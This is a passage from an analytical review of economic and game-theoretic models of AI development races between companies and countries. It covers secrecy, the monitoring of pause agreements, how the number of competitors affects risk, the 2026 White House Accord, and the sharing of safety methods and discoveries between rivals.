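| 1 or more | Any delay |

At a hazard rate of 0.9 and a delay of 0.61, a company that secretly raced would have a lead worth 84% more profit by the time its rival could first notice. The rival could then race too, but it would not close the gap. With any longer delay, the lead would be worth more to the company than the safety it had given up. This limit on the delay is much shorter at lower hazard rates, so secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing.

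Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an embedded outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organization METR, could track a company's internal research. This would make pacing possible in more cases, but racing would remain an equilibrium at every delay they consider, so companies would still pace only if they expected each other to.

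### Seeing conduct and seeing capability

Companies can judge how close the race is if they know each other's capabilities. If they can also see whether a rival is holding back, they can hold back on the condition that the rival does too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the companies know that they started level and wait only for news that the other has stopped.

The distinction is less sharp in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because the companies infer a rival's conduct from its capability. If a rival was at the safety threshold and is now above it, it must have advanced faster than the agreed pace. A single disclosure of a system's capability would not reveal this. The companies need repeated reports, early enough for a response to matter, and they need to know what speed counts as safe. This kind of transparency could support restraint even where a one-off announcement that two rivals are nearly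 level would intensify the race.

### Why a sustainable pause might not last

The companies in both models are identical apart from any lead, and neither learns from the other's research. They also can't trade concessions or decide how much to spend on safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the technology-sharing pacts that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. When the rewards of leadership are high, these rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

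In both models, observation is also free, and the delay before a company learns what its rival has done is constant. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks what happens when two countries must pay for monitoring and computing power keeps growing during a pause. In the main example, the laggard is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the laggard would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

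That is how long the leader has to notice and respond to a secret advance at the start of a joint pause. But if computing power doubles every six months, two years later the laggard could cover the same distance in only 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. An agreement can therefore become unsustainable even though both sides have kept to it and the gap between them hasn't changed.

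Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. If both countries verifiably did matching safety research during the pause, the limit would be 25.5 months. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes and on an illustrative forecast of AI progress, so they are not predictions. They show why a five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, might need cheaper monitoring or faster responses as it went on.

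Detection also deters cheating only if a country would act on it. In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating will restart development only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and danger. If racing is dangerous enough, the threat to restart may not be credible, in which case better monitoring alone will not deter a secret advance. In the most dangerous region of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, neither company needs such a threat, because pacing is worthwhile even against a rival that races.

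## Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

The models of Fudenberg and Koh include only two companies, so they cannot show the effect of adding a third. In the original model, an extra team usually raises the risk. Later models give conflicting results. In two from 2026, more companies make a race more dangerous, while in one from 2025, two competitors are usually worse than three or ten. In all of these models a disaster strikes everyone, but they differ in where a newcomer's resources come from and in whether the newcomer adds a danger of its own.

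### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes a disaster less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

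A simplified example with illustrative numbers and formulas shows how this can happen. Each firm devotes a share f of its resources to speed. Its chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to f, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability f. If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and every other firm's is 0. If there is a disaster, every firm's payoff is −1. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a firm that devoted everything to speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI.

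| Firms | Risk of disaster | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if every firm has four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 0.14 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 28.4% | −0.19 | 29.7% |

In the second column, each firm's resources stay the same as the number of firms grows. If eight firms instead shared the resources of two, the risk would be 26.5%, still higher than the 23.9% for two firms.

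With more than three firms in this example, the arrival of AGI is on average bad for each of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in their model, which they call a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI below this size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Market size here refers to the number of firms rather than the volume of sales, since UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, associates the safer side of the cutoff with fewer players.

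Dziuda, one of the researchers, explains that firms keep racing beyond the cutoff because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In the example with eight firms, a firm that races expects a loss of 0.13, after allowing for the delay before AGI arrives. If it dropped out while the other seven carried on as before, it would expect a loss of 0.19. Tan describes the same predicament for two states, where it depends on how much AGI is worth. In this model, adding firms can turn a race that participants expect to profit from into one they would all prefer to call off.

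The cutoff also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. In the paper's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. The example suggests that this is because each firm is always weighing a quick, careless win against the outcome it expects if the race continues. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so that expected outcome counts for more. A firm that expects a gain then has more to lose by being careless and shifts resources to safety, while one that expects a loss has more reason to win quickly and shifts them to speed. With three firms, the expected outcome is zero, so bringing it closer doesn't change how a firm divides its resources between the two.

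This makes limits on computing power harder to judge. According to UChicago Harris, such limits can backfire where there are few firms, because firms with more resources could use them to increase safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

Even in this model, competitors' priorities matter as well as their number. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious and improve the overall outcome, although it would add a competitor. In the small example, a careful rival has this effect because losing to it is less dangerous, so a firm has less reason to rush.

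### When two is the worst number

Polborn, who also worked on *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In the model with an unknown danger threshold, a single developer is safer than two because it has no rival to beat, but adding more players beyond two usually makes everyone more cautious.

In the example used earlier, two players faced a 6.7% chance of disaster. For N players, the formula for the risk is

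1 / (1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)),

where v is the value of winning relative to avoiding disaster (0.1 here) and α measures how much power improves the odds (3 here). The risk falls to 6.1% with three players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten.

This is because, in Polborn's model, recklessness helps a player less as N grows, while the expected harm to that player hardly changes. A small increase in power improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two equal players and 0.09 with ten. With many rivals, a slightly stronger technology seldom changes who wins. But a player can cause a disaster without winning, and the disaster is just as bad for that player however many others it harms. In the original model without information about capabilities, the gain from cutting safety stays the same as teams join, while the expected harm shrinks because a team's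 carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins.

The result requires that no player values the prize more than avoiding disaster. Polborn considers this a mild assumption, because a player who valued the two equally would accept a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. But in the original model's terms, it limits enmity to 0.5. The proof implies that above this level a third player makes the race more dangerous, and above about 0.83 a fourth does too. At full enmity, where losing is as bad as a disaster, every added player raises the risk. The disagreement with the original model is therefore partly about how much competitors hate to lose.

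The risk also depends on how much a new competitor values winning. The comparison assumes that the most eager player stays the same, and that player alone determines how much recklessness an equilibrium allows. If a third player valued winning twice as much as the first two, the risk would rise from 6.7% to 11.1%. A policy that kept out one especially determined competitor could therefore improve safety more than a policy that reduced the number of cautious competitors.

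In Polborn's model, players give up power when they hold back, but they spend nothing on safety and gain nothing by finishing early. The model therefore describes competing products already on their way to market better than it describes a race for a single breakthrough, where firms must decide how to use limited staff and computing power.

### The contest and the neglected danger

Companies may race because they want to beat each other, or because each ignores much of the danger it creates for others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan tries to separate these two reasons. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and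 the rest is used to serve customers.

A laboratory that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger of its existing systems. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra knowledge is larger than the harm from the longer exposure. If all laboratories delayed together by one more month, the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) would fall by some amount, V. Now suppose that only one of N laboratories considers arriving a month later.

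1. It causes 1/N of the danger, so its delay reduces the cumulative hazard by V/N.
2. It waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it the monthly discount rate r.
3. It falls behind its rivals, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake.
4. It therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

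A common rule would slow all laboratories equally, so none would fall behind. Together they would count the whole reduction V, so they would accept another month whenever V was at least r.

With three laboratories, r is 0.25%. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by just 0.25 percentage points, but a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.25 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, neglect of the danger to others for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. The following table shows what happens when each motive is absent.

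| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no neglect of others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neglect of others, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the 69-point gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which motive we remove first. Removing the contest from the full race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If we first make each laboratory count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

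The order matters so much because the two motives multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it causes behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Neither motive alone produces a research share close to the full race's 50%.

The common rule in this scenario nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. The research finishes within six years only because computing power doubles every six months. If the laboratories could agree to a delay of at most a year, the best common rule would allow 7.7% of computing power for capability research and still leave a 47% chance of disaster. The rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, so it does not account for the harm a disaster would do to everyone else or the benefits customers would lose by waiting.

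### What the numbers rest on

Gan calls the results scenario calculations and does not estimate them from the behaviour of real companies. The number of laboratories, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the fall in risk to 40% if companies must make a case for their systems' safety. The project bases these figures on judgment. Gan assumes the discount rate, the growth of computing power, the 5% for safety, the prize's share of one half and the 50% that racing laboratories devote to capability research.

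To match those targets, Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause reduces the risk to 40%, and sets κ so that racing laboratories want to spend exactly 50% on capability research. At the fitted κ, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest's 7.5 points are thus due to the part of the assumed speed that impatience and neglect cannot account for. If real laboratories hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, this method would attribute their haste to the prize.

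The result also depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so neglect of others explains more of the gap. The common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

The fit fails below a full-speed risk of about 12%, where laboratories would go this fast even without a prize. Risks that low are plausible, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes that a rapid takeoff is already happening. That is reasonable, but the share of the blame assigned to the contest then depends on a probability about which experts disagree widely.

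The fit also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so a laboratory that hurries avoids more exposure. At a 50% research share, this exposure is 6.4 points a month in a nine-month takeoff, compared with 2.6 in an 18-month one, while the benefit of extra safety knowledge stays at about 11. No value of κ makes laboratories settle on 50% in the nine-month takeoff. If κ keeps its original value, they race harder, using the maximum of 95%. The fit fails as well if the target for the risk after the pause is more than about 49%, or if the danger comes mostly from having powerful systems rather than from developing new ones.

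### Adding laboratories

In Gan's main scenario, two laboratories spend 11% on capability research and face a 53% chance of disaster. Three laboratories spend 50% and face a 75% chance. Four or five spend the maximum of 95% and face an 81% chance. Each added laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and makes each laboratory responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

Unlike the firms that share a fixed pool, these laboratories each have their own computing power, so a newcomer adds to the industry's total. But the scenario assumes that five laboratories are no more dangerous than three if all spend the same share on research. This isolates the effect on incentives but ignores the most obvious reason why more laboratories might be dangerous, which is that there are more places for something to go wrong.

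Gan also considers laboratories that each carry a fixed amount of danger. With two laboratories, each will wait another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 7.5 points. This threshold rises to 8.25 points with three laboratories and falls back to 7.5 with five, because beyond three, each has a smaller chance of the prize and less reason to rush. The total risk still rises with every laboratory added, from one to five, because the danger each one adds outweighs any extra caution. More careful behavior by individual companies in a crowded industry is therefore not good evidence that the industry is safer.

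### One laboratory slows down

If one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two, free to choose their own shares, reduce them from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if applied to all three.

Most of this improvement comes from the restrained laboratory itself. If its rivals hadn't responded, the risk would have fallen to 61%. Its rivals respond only weakly because they still compete with each other for the prize. A milder limit is no more effective when only one laboratory adopts it. If one laboratory restricts itself to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

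Gan shows that when one laboratory makes a small act of restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is small. In the main scenario, which lies exactly on the boundary, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safer development, sometimes to the benefit of all. In both models, the commitment has to be credible. A laboratory that had only promised to follow the common rule would break its promise, because at the speed the rule sets, another month of delay reduces the hazard by 0.25 points, and a racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.25 points to accept the delay.

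This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that calls for limits while racing at full speed may want a slower race that it cannot bring about alone, though it may also be hypocritical.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page pact as deliberately light and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also reports that it is voluntary.

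The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, which Gan describes. First, internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

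Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since a laboratory that speeds up gains as much as before. Writing the four layers into law would not change this. The accord could still reduce the danger by making laboratories put more effort into safety. If all three raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

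A fall of 21 percentage points would be a large achievement for a voluntary pact, and nothing in the accord commits the companies to a fivefold increase in safety research. The prediction about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumption that audits cannot delay a project. A real board might postpone a system after an alarming report. The model does not represent how well auditors and boards work, so we cannot use it to estimate how often that would happen, but it does show why companies under competitive pressure would be reluctant to postpone a system.

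### Why more teams could be safer in the original model

As an exception, extra teams reduce the risk in the original model if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At full enmity and a capability range of 10, for example, five teams are safer than two because the best of five is less likely to be weak and reckless.

This exception doesn't arise in Gan's model because the laboratories are identical. A newcomer can't be the strong, careful competitor that beats the reckless ones, so it adds only rivalry and, in the version with a fixed danger per laboratory, risk.

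Even when teams differ in ability, the exception depends on newcomers bringing their own resources. If five teams instead had to share the resources of two, and this reduced the capability range in proportion, from 10 to 4, the original formula would give a risk of 33%, compared with 1.3% for the two teams. In this setting, splitting up an existing project is therefore much more dangerous than letting an independent competitor join.

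The exception also depends on the losing teams being harmless. If the teams kept the safety levels they choose in the original model, but every team's system could independently cause a disaster, the risk would be 19% with two teams and 76% with five. Teams that knew this would take more care, so these figures overstate the danger, but they show that the original result depends heavily on weak, reckless teams never getting to use what they have built. The players in Polborn's model can all cause a disaster too, but adding players can still make them safer because they all face the same unknown threshold. Once one player has tested a given level of power, another at the same level adds no further risk. Real AI systems would resemble this case if their dangers came from a common level of capability, but not if they came from mistakes that each company makes separately.

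## Does sharing knowledge between rivals reduce the danger?

Rivals in a technology race can affect each other even when neither means to, and the models treat four of these spillovers separately. In these models, competitors are less careful when one rival's careless test can harm both. Sharing safety methods helps most when the improvement is large, or when competitors are already going as fast as they can. One side's capability findings may also speed up the other, which makes the race safer only if it takes away the reason to race. Finally, a company can learn whether a technology is safe by watching a rival deploy it, and this can lead companies either to rush or to wait.

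### When the loser's carelessness counts too

In the original model, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, because real races often involve a series of tests, any of which can go wrong. A disaster still strikes everyone. They give the winner's safety a weight γ between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. The model is the same as the original at γ = 1, and both states' safety matters equally at γ = 0.5.

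The weights always add up to 1, so a second careless state doesn't add danger of its own. The change affects only who benefits from a state's precautions. Suppose neither state knows any capabilities, and one raises its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Half the time it wins, and its own success becomes more likely by γε.
2. Half the time it loses, and its rival's success becomes more likely by (1 − γ)ε. But a rival's success is worth only 1 − e to it, where e is enmity.
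3. The expected benefit is therefore (ε/2) × [1 − e(1 − γ)], instead of ε/2 in the original model. The cost, a lower chance of winning, is the same as before.

Equilibrium safety falls by a fraction e(1 − γ), unless it was already at its ceiling. With an enmity of 0.9, a capability range of 1.44, no luck and equal weights, safety falls from 80% to 44%, so the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because part of each state's care now makes its rival's victory safer. The effect would disappear if the states didn't mind who won. They compare it to Todd Sandler's observation that countries have cut sulfur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because a country keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulfur.

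The effect is less uniform when each state knows its own capability. In the same example, the weakest states take full precautions, because they will lose anyway and their care still protects them. Safety drops to about 26% for a state a quarter of the way up the capability range, then rises to 54% at the top, where it would be 76% if only the winner's safety counted. The risk rises from 49% to 61%, nearly all because the weaker state's precautions count as well as the stronger one's, since the states' average safety hardly changes. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations, in which the risk also rises with the loser's weight.

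### Safety methods that everyone can use

Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every developer about it, yet years later deployed systems are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this puzzle to introduce the safety-performance trade-off model, which Robert Trager developed with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

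In the model, a curve gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a developer can build a safer system with the same performance or a more capable one at the same level of risk. Competitors may use some or all of the improvement to raise performance, because a more capable system is more likely to win.

The outcome depends on how far the developers had already pushed performance. If they cared little about safety, they may already have been at the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. They then can't use the improvement to gain performance, so the risk falls. If they cared somewhat about safety, they were holding back on performance, and a small improvement may only encourage them to hold back less. According to Modeling Cooperation, only the largest improvements are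 sure to make these developers' systems safer.

In Polborn's model of an unknown danger threshold, competitors cancel out safety improvements completely, but this result has a similar limit. In the two-player example, improvements start to help once even the most powerful technology carries a risk below 6.7%, because the players then have no more power to add.

Better safety methods can even raise the total risk in the trade-off model. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The model's assumption that safety improvements don't help researchers push the performance boundary outwards may matter more. If they did help, even reckless developers would offset some of the safety gain.

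Emery-Xu and colleagues report that states in a 2021 version of the model choose more safety when the trade-off between safety and performance is more concave, meaning that each further sacrifice of safety adds less performance than the last. A shared method that makes moderately safe systems almost as capable as very unsafe ones would therefore help more than one that makes every system a little safer.

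### Safety research as part of an agreement

A pause agreement can prevent countries from using safety improvements to go faster. In the country model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a term under which the laggard does as much safety research as the leader. If the countries pause for 36 months, this term cuts the chance of a global disaster in the simulations from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan then applies this reduction to the game in which the countries decide whether to keep the agreement. Gan assumes the risk is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Matched safety research lowers the 10% to 6.8%. This makes the agreement more valuable, so the countries will pay more for monitoring, and it makes cheating less tempting. They can keep the agreement as long as the laggard would need at least 5.4 months to catch up, down from 6.9 months without the research.

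This result holds only if the safety gains end with the agreement. Gan assumes that if either country cheats, the laggard returns to its own weaker safety programme. But the laggard would keep any methods the leader had already explained. If those methods reduced all three risks by the same proportion, racing and cheating would seem less dangerous too. Under Gan's formulas, the agreement would then require a catch-up time of at least 12.6 months. The laggard needs only 12 months even at the start, so the countries could not sustain the agreement at all. They would race at a risk of 27% instead of pausing at 10%. The partners may therefore do better to commit to ongoing safety work that stops if the agreement fails than to have the leader share everything it knows at the beginning.

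### Findings that reach the laggard anyway

Some capability findings spread without any agreement, through publications, for example. In Gan's model, the laggard's speed is a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is its distance from the leader, and δ is the share of that distance that it closes each month with ideas from the leader. If the leader halts and both a and δ stay constant, the laggard catches up after

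ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

The logarithm appears because the laggard has less and less left to learn from a leader that has stopped, until it has only its own research. Growing computing power complicates the formula in the main scenario, where the laggard starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up.

A laggard that depends on the leader's ideas therefore gives the leader more room to pause. A laggard that gets 81% of its progress from the leader catches up in 12 months. At the same initial speed, it would take 7.6 months if it got 41% from the leader, and only six if it got nothing. Letting more ideas spread wouldn't give the leader more time, though, because it would also make the laggard faster. With the laggard's own research unchanged, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader pauses for as long as it can without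 losing its lead while the laggard races, the chance of a global disaster falls from 29% to 18%.

The leader can also slow down without stopping. It never loses its lead, however freely ideas spread, if it advances at least as fast as the laggard could through its own research alone, because the laggard would have nothing left to learn from it if they drew level. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs to use only 0.86% of its computing power for capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50% at full speed.

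### Paying a laggard with discoveries

When ideas spread by themselves, the leader gets nothing in return. Stafford and Trager ask when a leader could instead trade its ideas for a laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. They call such a pact *The IAEA Solution*, after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the model in their preliminary draft, two states decide in each period whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may separately cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings income in every later period. The states split the income from discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from those only it has. Any discovery that advances the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting reward and the loser a lasting penalty. Nobody knows in advance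 how many discoveries this will take.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the last discovery, transformative AI, for itself. If the laggard does research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing permanently.

The leader gives up half the income from each discovery it shares, but is sure to win and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but gets a growing income without paying for research. Whether both gain enough depends on the gap between them. In one of the draft's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one frontier discovery in ten leads to transformative AI. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing.

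- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- If it is two behind, both states keep the pact.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it will probably win without giving anything away.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader always prefers to keep its discoveries because a race is no longer enough of a threat. The income from ordinary discoveries must also be in a middle range. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, or the leader shares with it to avoid its accidents. If it is very high, no pact is possible at any gap. Stafford and colleagues had found that, without a pact, the danger of a wide gap depends on how hostile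 the states are. In this model, the gap also determines whether a pact is possible.

Paying a rival doesn't always work as a substitute for sharing knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race and shares nothing, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, so the leader has less reason to begin paying. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. In some cases only payments work, particularly when the leader wouldn't share at the existing gap.

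The pact can survive weak monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret but can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the cheating. The laggard still prefers to comply in some settings, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader must share something new at fixed intervals. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the pact then collapses even though nobody cheated.

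Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final text of 1968 promised them peaceful nuclear technology. This resembles the Goldilocks effect, since those several countries were close enough to be a threat but far enough behind to accept. The evidence that such sharing prevents proliferation is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. People who work on civilian reactors also learn skills that are useful for weapons. A pact on AI would have the same problem if the shared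 discoveries brought the laggard closer to the technology it had renounced.

Even a successful pact removes only part of the danger. Accidents become half as frequent because only one state does research, but the leader continues its research as fast as before. In the model, transformative AI itself carries no risk, and neither state can spend more on safety. Stafford and Trager expect a leader without competition to take more care, which is plausible, but their model can't confirm it.

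### Publishing everything at once

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a more radical form of sharing, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Gan finds that this slows the laboratories to the pace they would choose together.

1. All laboratories now work from one common frontier. A laboratory that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so it can't get ahead and has no better chance of the prize.
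2. A laboratory no longer neglects the danger it creates for the others. Its contribution has the same proportional effect on the shared danger and on the arrival date, so it weighs the two as a common rule would.

In the three-laboratory scenario, the share of computing power that goes to capability research therefore falls from 50% to the common rule's 0.06%.

In Gan's model, pooling their findings makes laboratories slower, and this would still be true if pooling made research more productive. The model's formula averages the laboratories' efforts, so three that share everything advance no faster than one alone, whereas real laboratories would save duplicated work. If the formula included that saving, the same condition would still determine the overall pace, and each laboratory would contribute less.

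The weak point of Gan's model is its assumption that every laboratory publishes everything. Gan notes that laboratories actually release their work late, and they keep their head start until they do. Under the model's contest formula, a six-month delay would multiply a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Laboratories would also have good reason to keep some research private, because a secret finding is worth most when everyone else is publishing. Gan's model has no threat that would make a laboratory keep sharing, unlike the pact between a leader and a laggard.

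Foreign rivals are a further problem because they can read what the laboratories publish without slowing down themselves. In Gan's country model, if the leading country's laboratories slow to a research share of 0.06%, the foreign laggard overtakes them after about 13.6 months, even if ideas spread no faster than before. Of the constant research shares that keep the country ahead, 2.5% best balances risk and delay. The chance of a global disaster is then 57%, of which 33 percentage points come from the laggard's own systems. Immediate publication can therefore slow a race among laboratories under one government, but it could leave the most dangerous part of an international race unchanged.

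### Waiting to see what happens to a rival

A company can also learn from what a rival's product does after its release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each deploy an AI system now or wait one period. A system is unsafe with a known probability. If a company deploys an unsafe system, it pays for some of the harm, society bears the rest, and the company withdraws the system. Unlike the disasters in the other models, the harm doesn't affect the rival.

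A company that waits can test its system privately, but the test may miss a problem. It also sees whether its rival's system was safe. The more alike the two systems are, the more the company learns about its own. Choi and colleagues think AI systems are becoming more alike because developers adapt many of them from a few underlying models. But if the rival's system is safe, the rival keeps more than half of the market when the waiting company enters.

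In this example, tests always detect an unsafe system, so companies learn nothing from deploying early. A system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its developer 1. A company that deploys first keeps 80% of the market. The table shows each company's expected profit, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| A company's choice | Unrelated systems | Identical systems |
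|---|---|---|
| Waits, and so does its rival | 0.349 | 0.225 |
| Deploys early while its rival waits | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Waits while its rival deploys early | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| Deploys early, and so does its rival | 0.299 | 0.175 |

If the companies' systems are unrelated, each company does best to copy the other, as in a stag hunt. Both may wait, or both may rush for fear of missing out. Identical systems turn the game into a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each company does better by deploying early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if they waited. This happens because similarity raises the chance that both systems are safe, from 20% to 45%. Each company is then more likely to face a competitor later, so an early hold on customers is worth more. In this example, the companies are certain to rush once the correlation between their systems exceeds about 0.53.

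Similarity can also have the opposite effect if tests are poor. Suppose the systems are identical and 60% likely to be unsafe, tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first company to deploy keeps 60% of the market. If one company deploys early, the other learns from the result whether its own system is safe. The second company then expects a profit of 0.16, while the first expects only 0.04. Both therefore wait, and each expects 0.07, although each would expect 0.10 if both deployed early.

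Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they mean insufficient to maximize the companies' joint profit. They show that when an unsafe system would do great harm to society, social welfare is highest if nobody deploys early, unless later benefits count for considerably more than early ones. So the companies' wish to let someone else go first can make the public safer.

Greater similarity between systems generally increases rushing where the first mover has a large advantage and worsens insufficient entry where that advantage is small. Publishing capability findings could make a rush more or less likely, since it makes systems more alike but may also help latecomers win customers. In the example with perfect tests, the companies have no reason to rush if the first mover gets no lasting advantage. But if customers stay with the first product regardless, publication could make a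 rush more likely.

All of this assumes that developers can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. That is reasonable for a faulty product, but no rival would survive to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

### Choosing what to share

The case for sharing is strongest for safety methods that competitors can't easily use to move faster. These include large improvements, and methods shared among developers that have already reached the limit of what they can build. Giving moderately careful rivals a small improvement may achieve little, and if they have agreed to pause, it may weaken the agreement by making them less afraid of a race.

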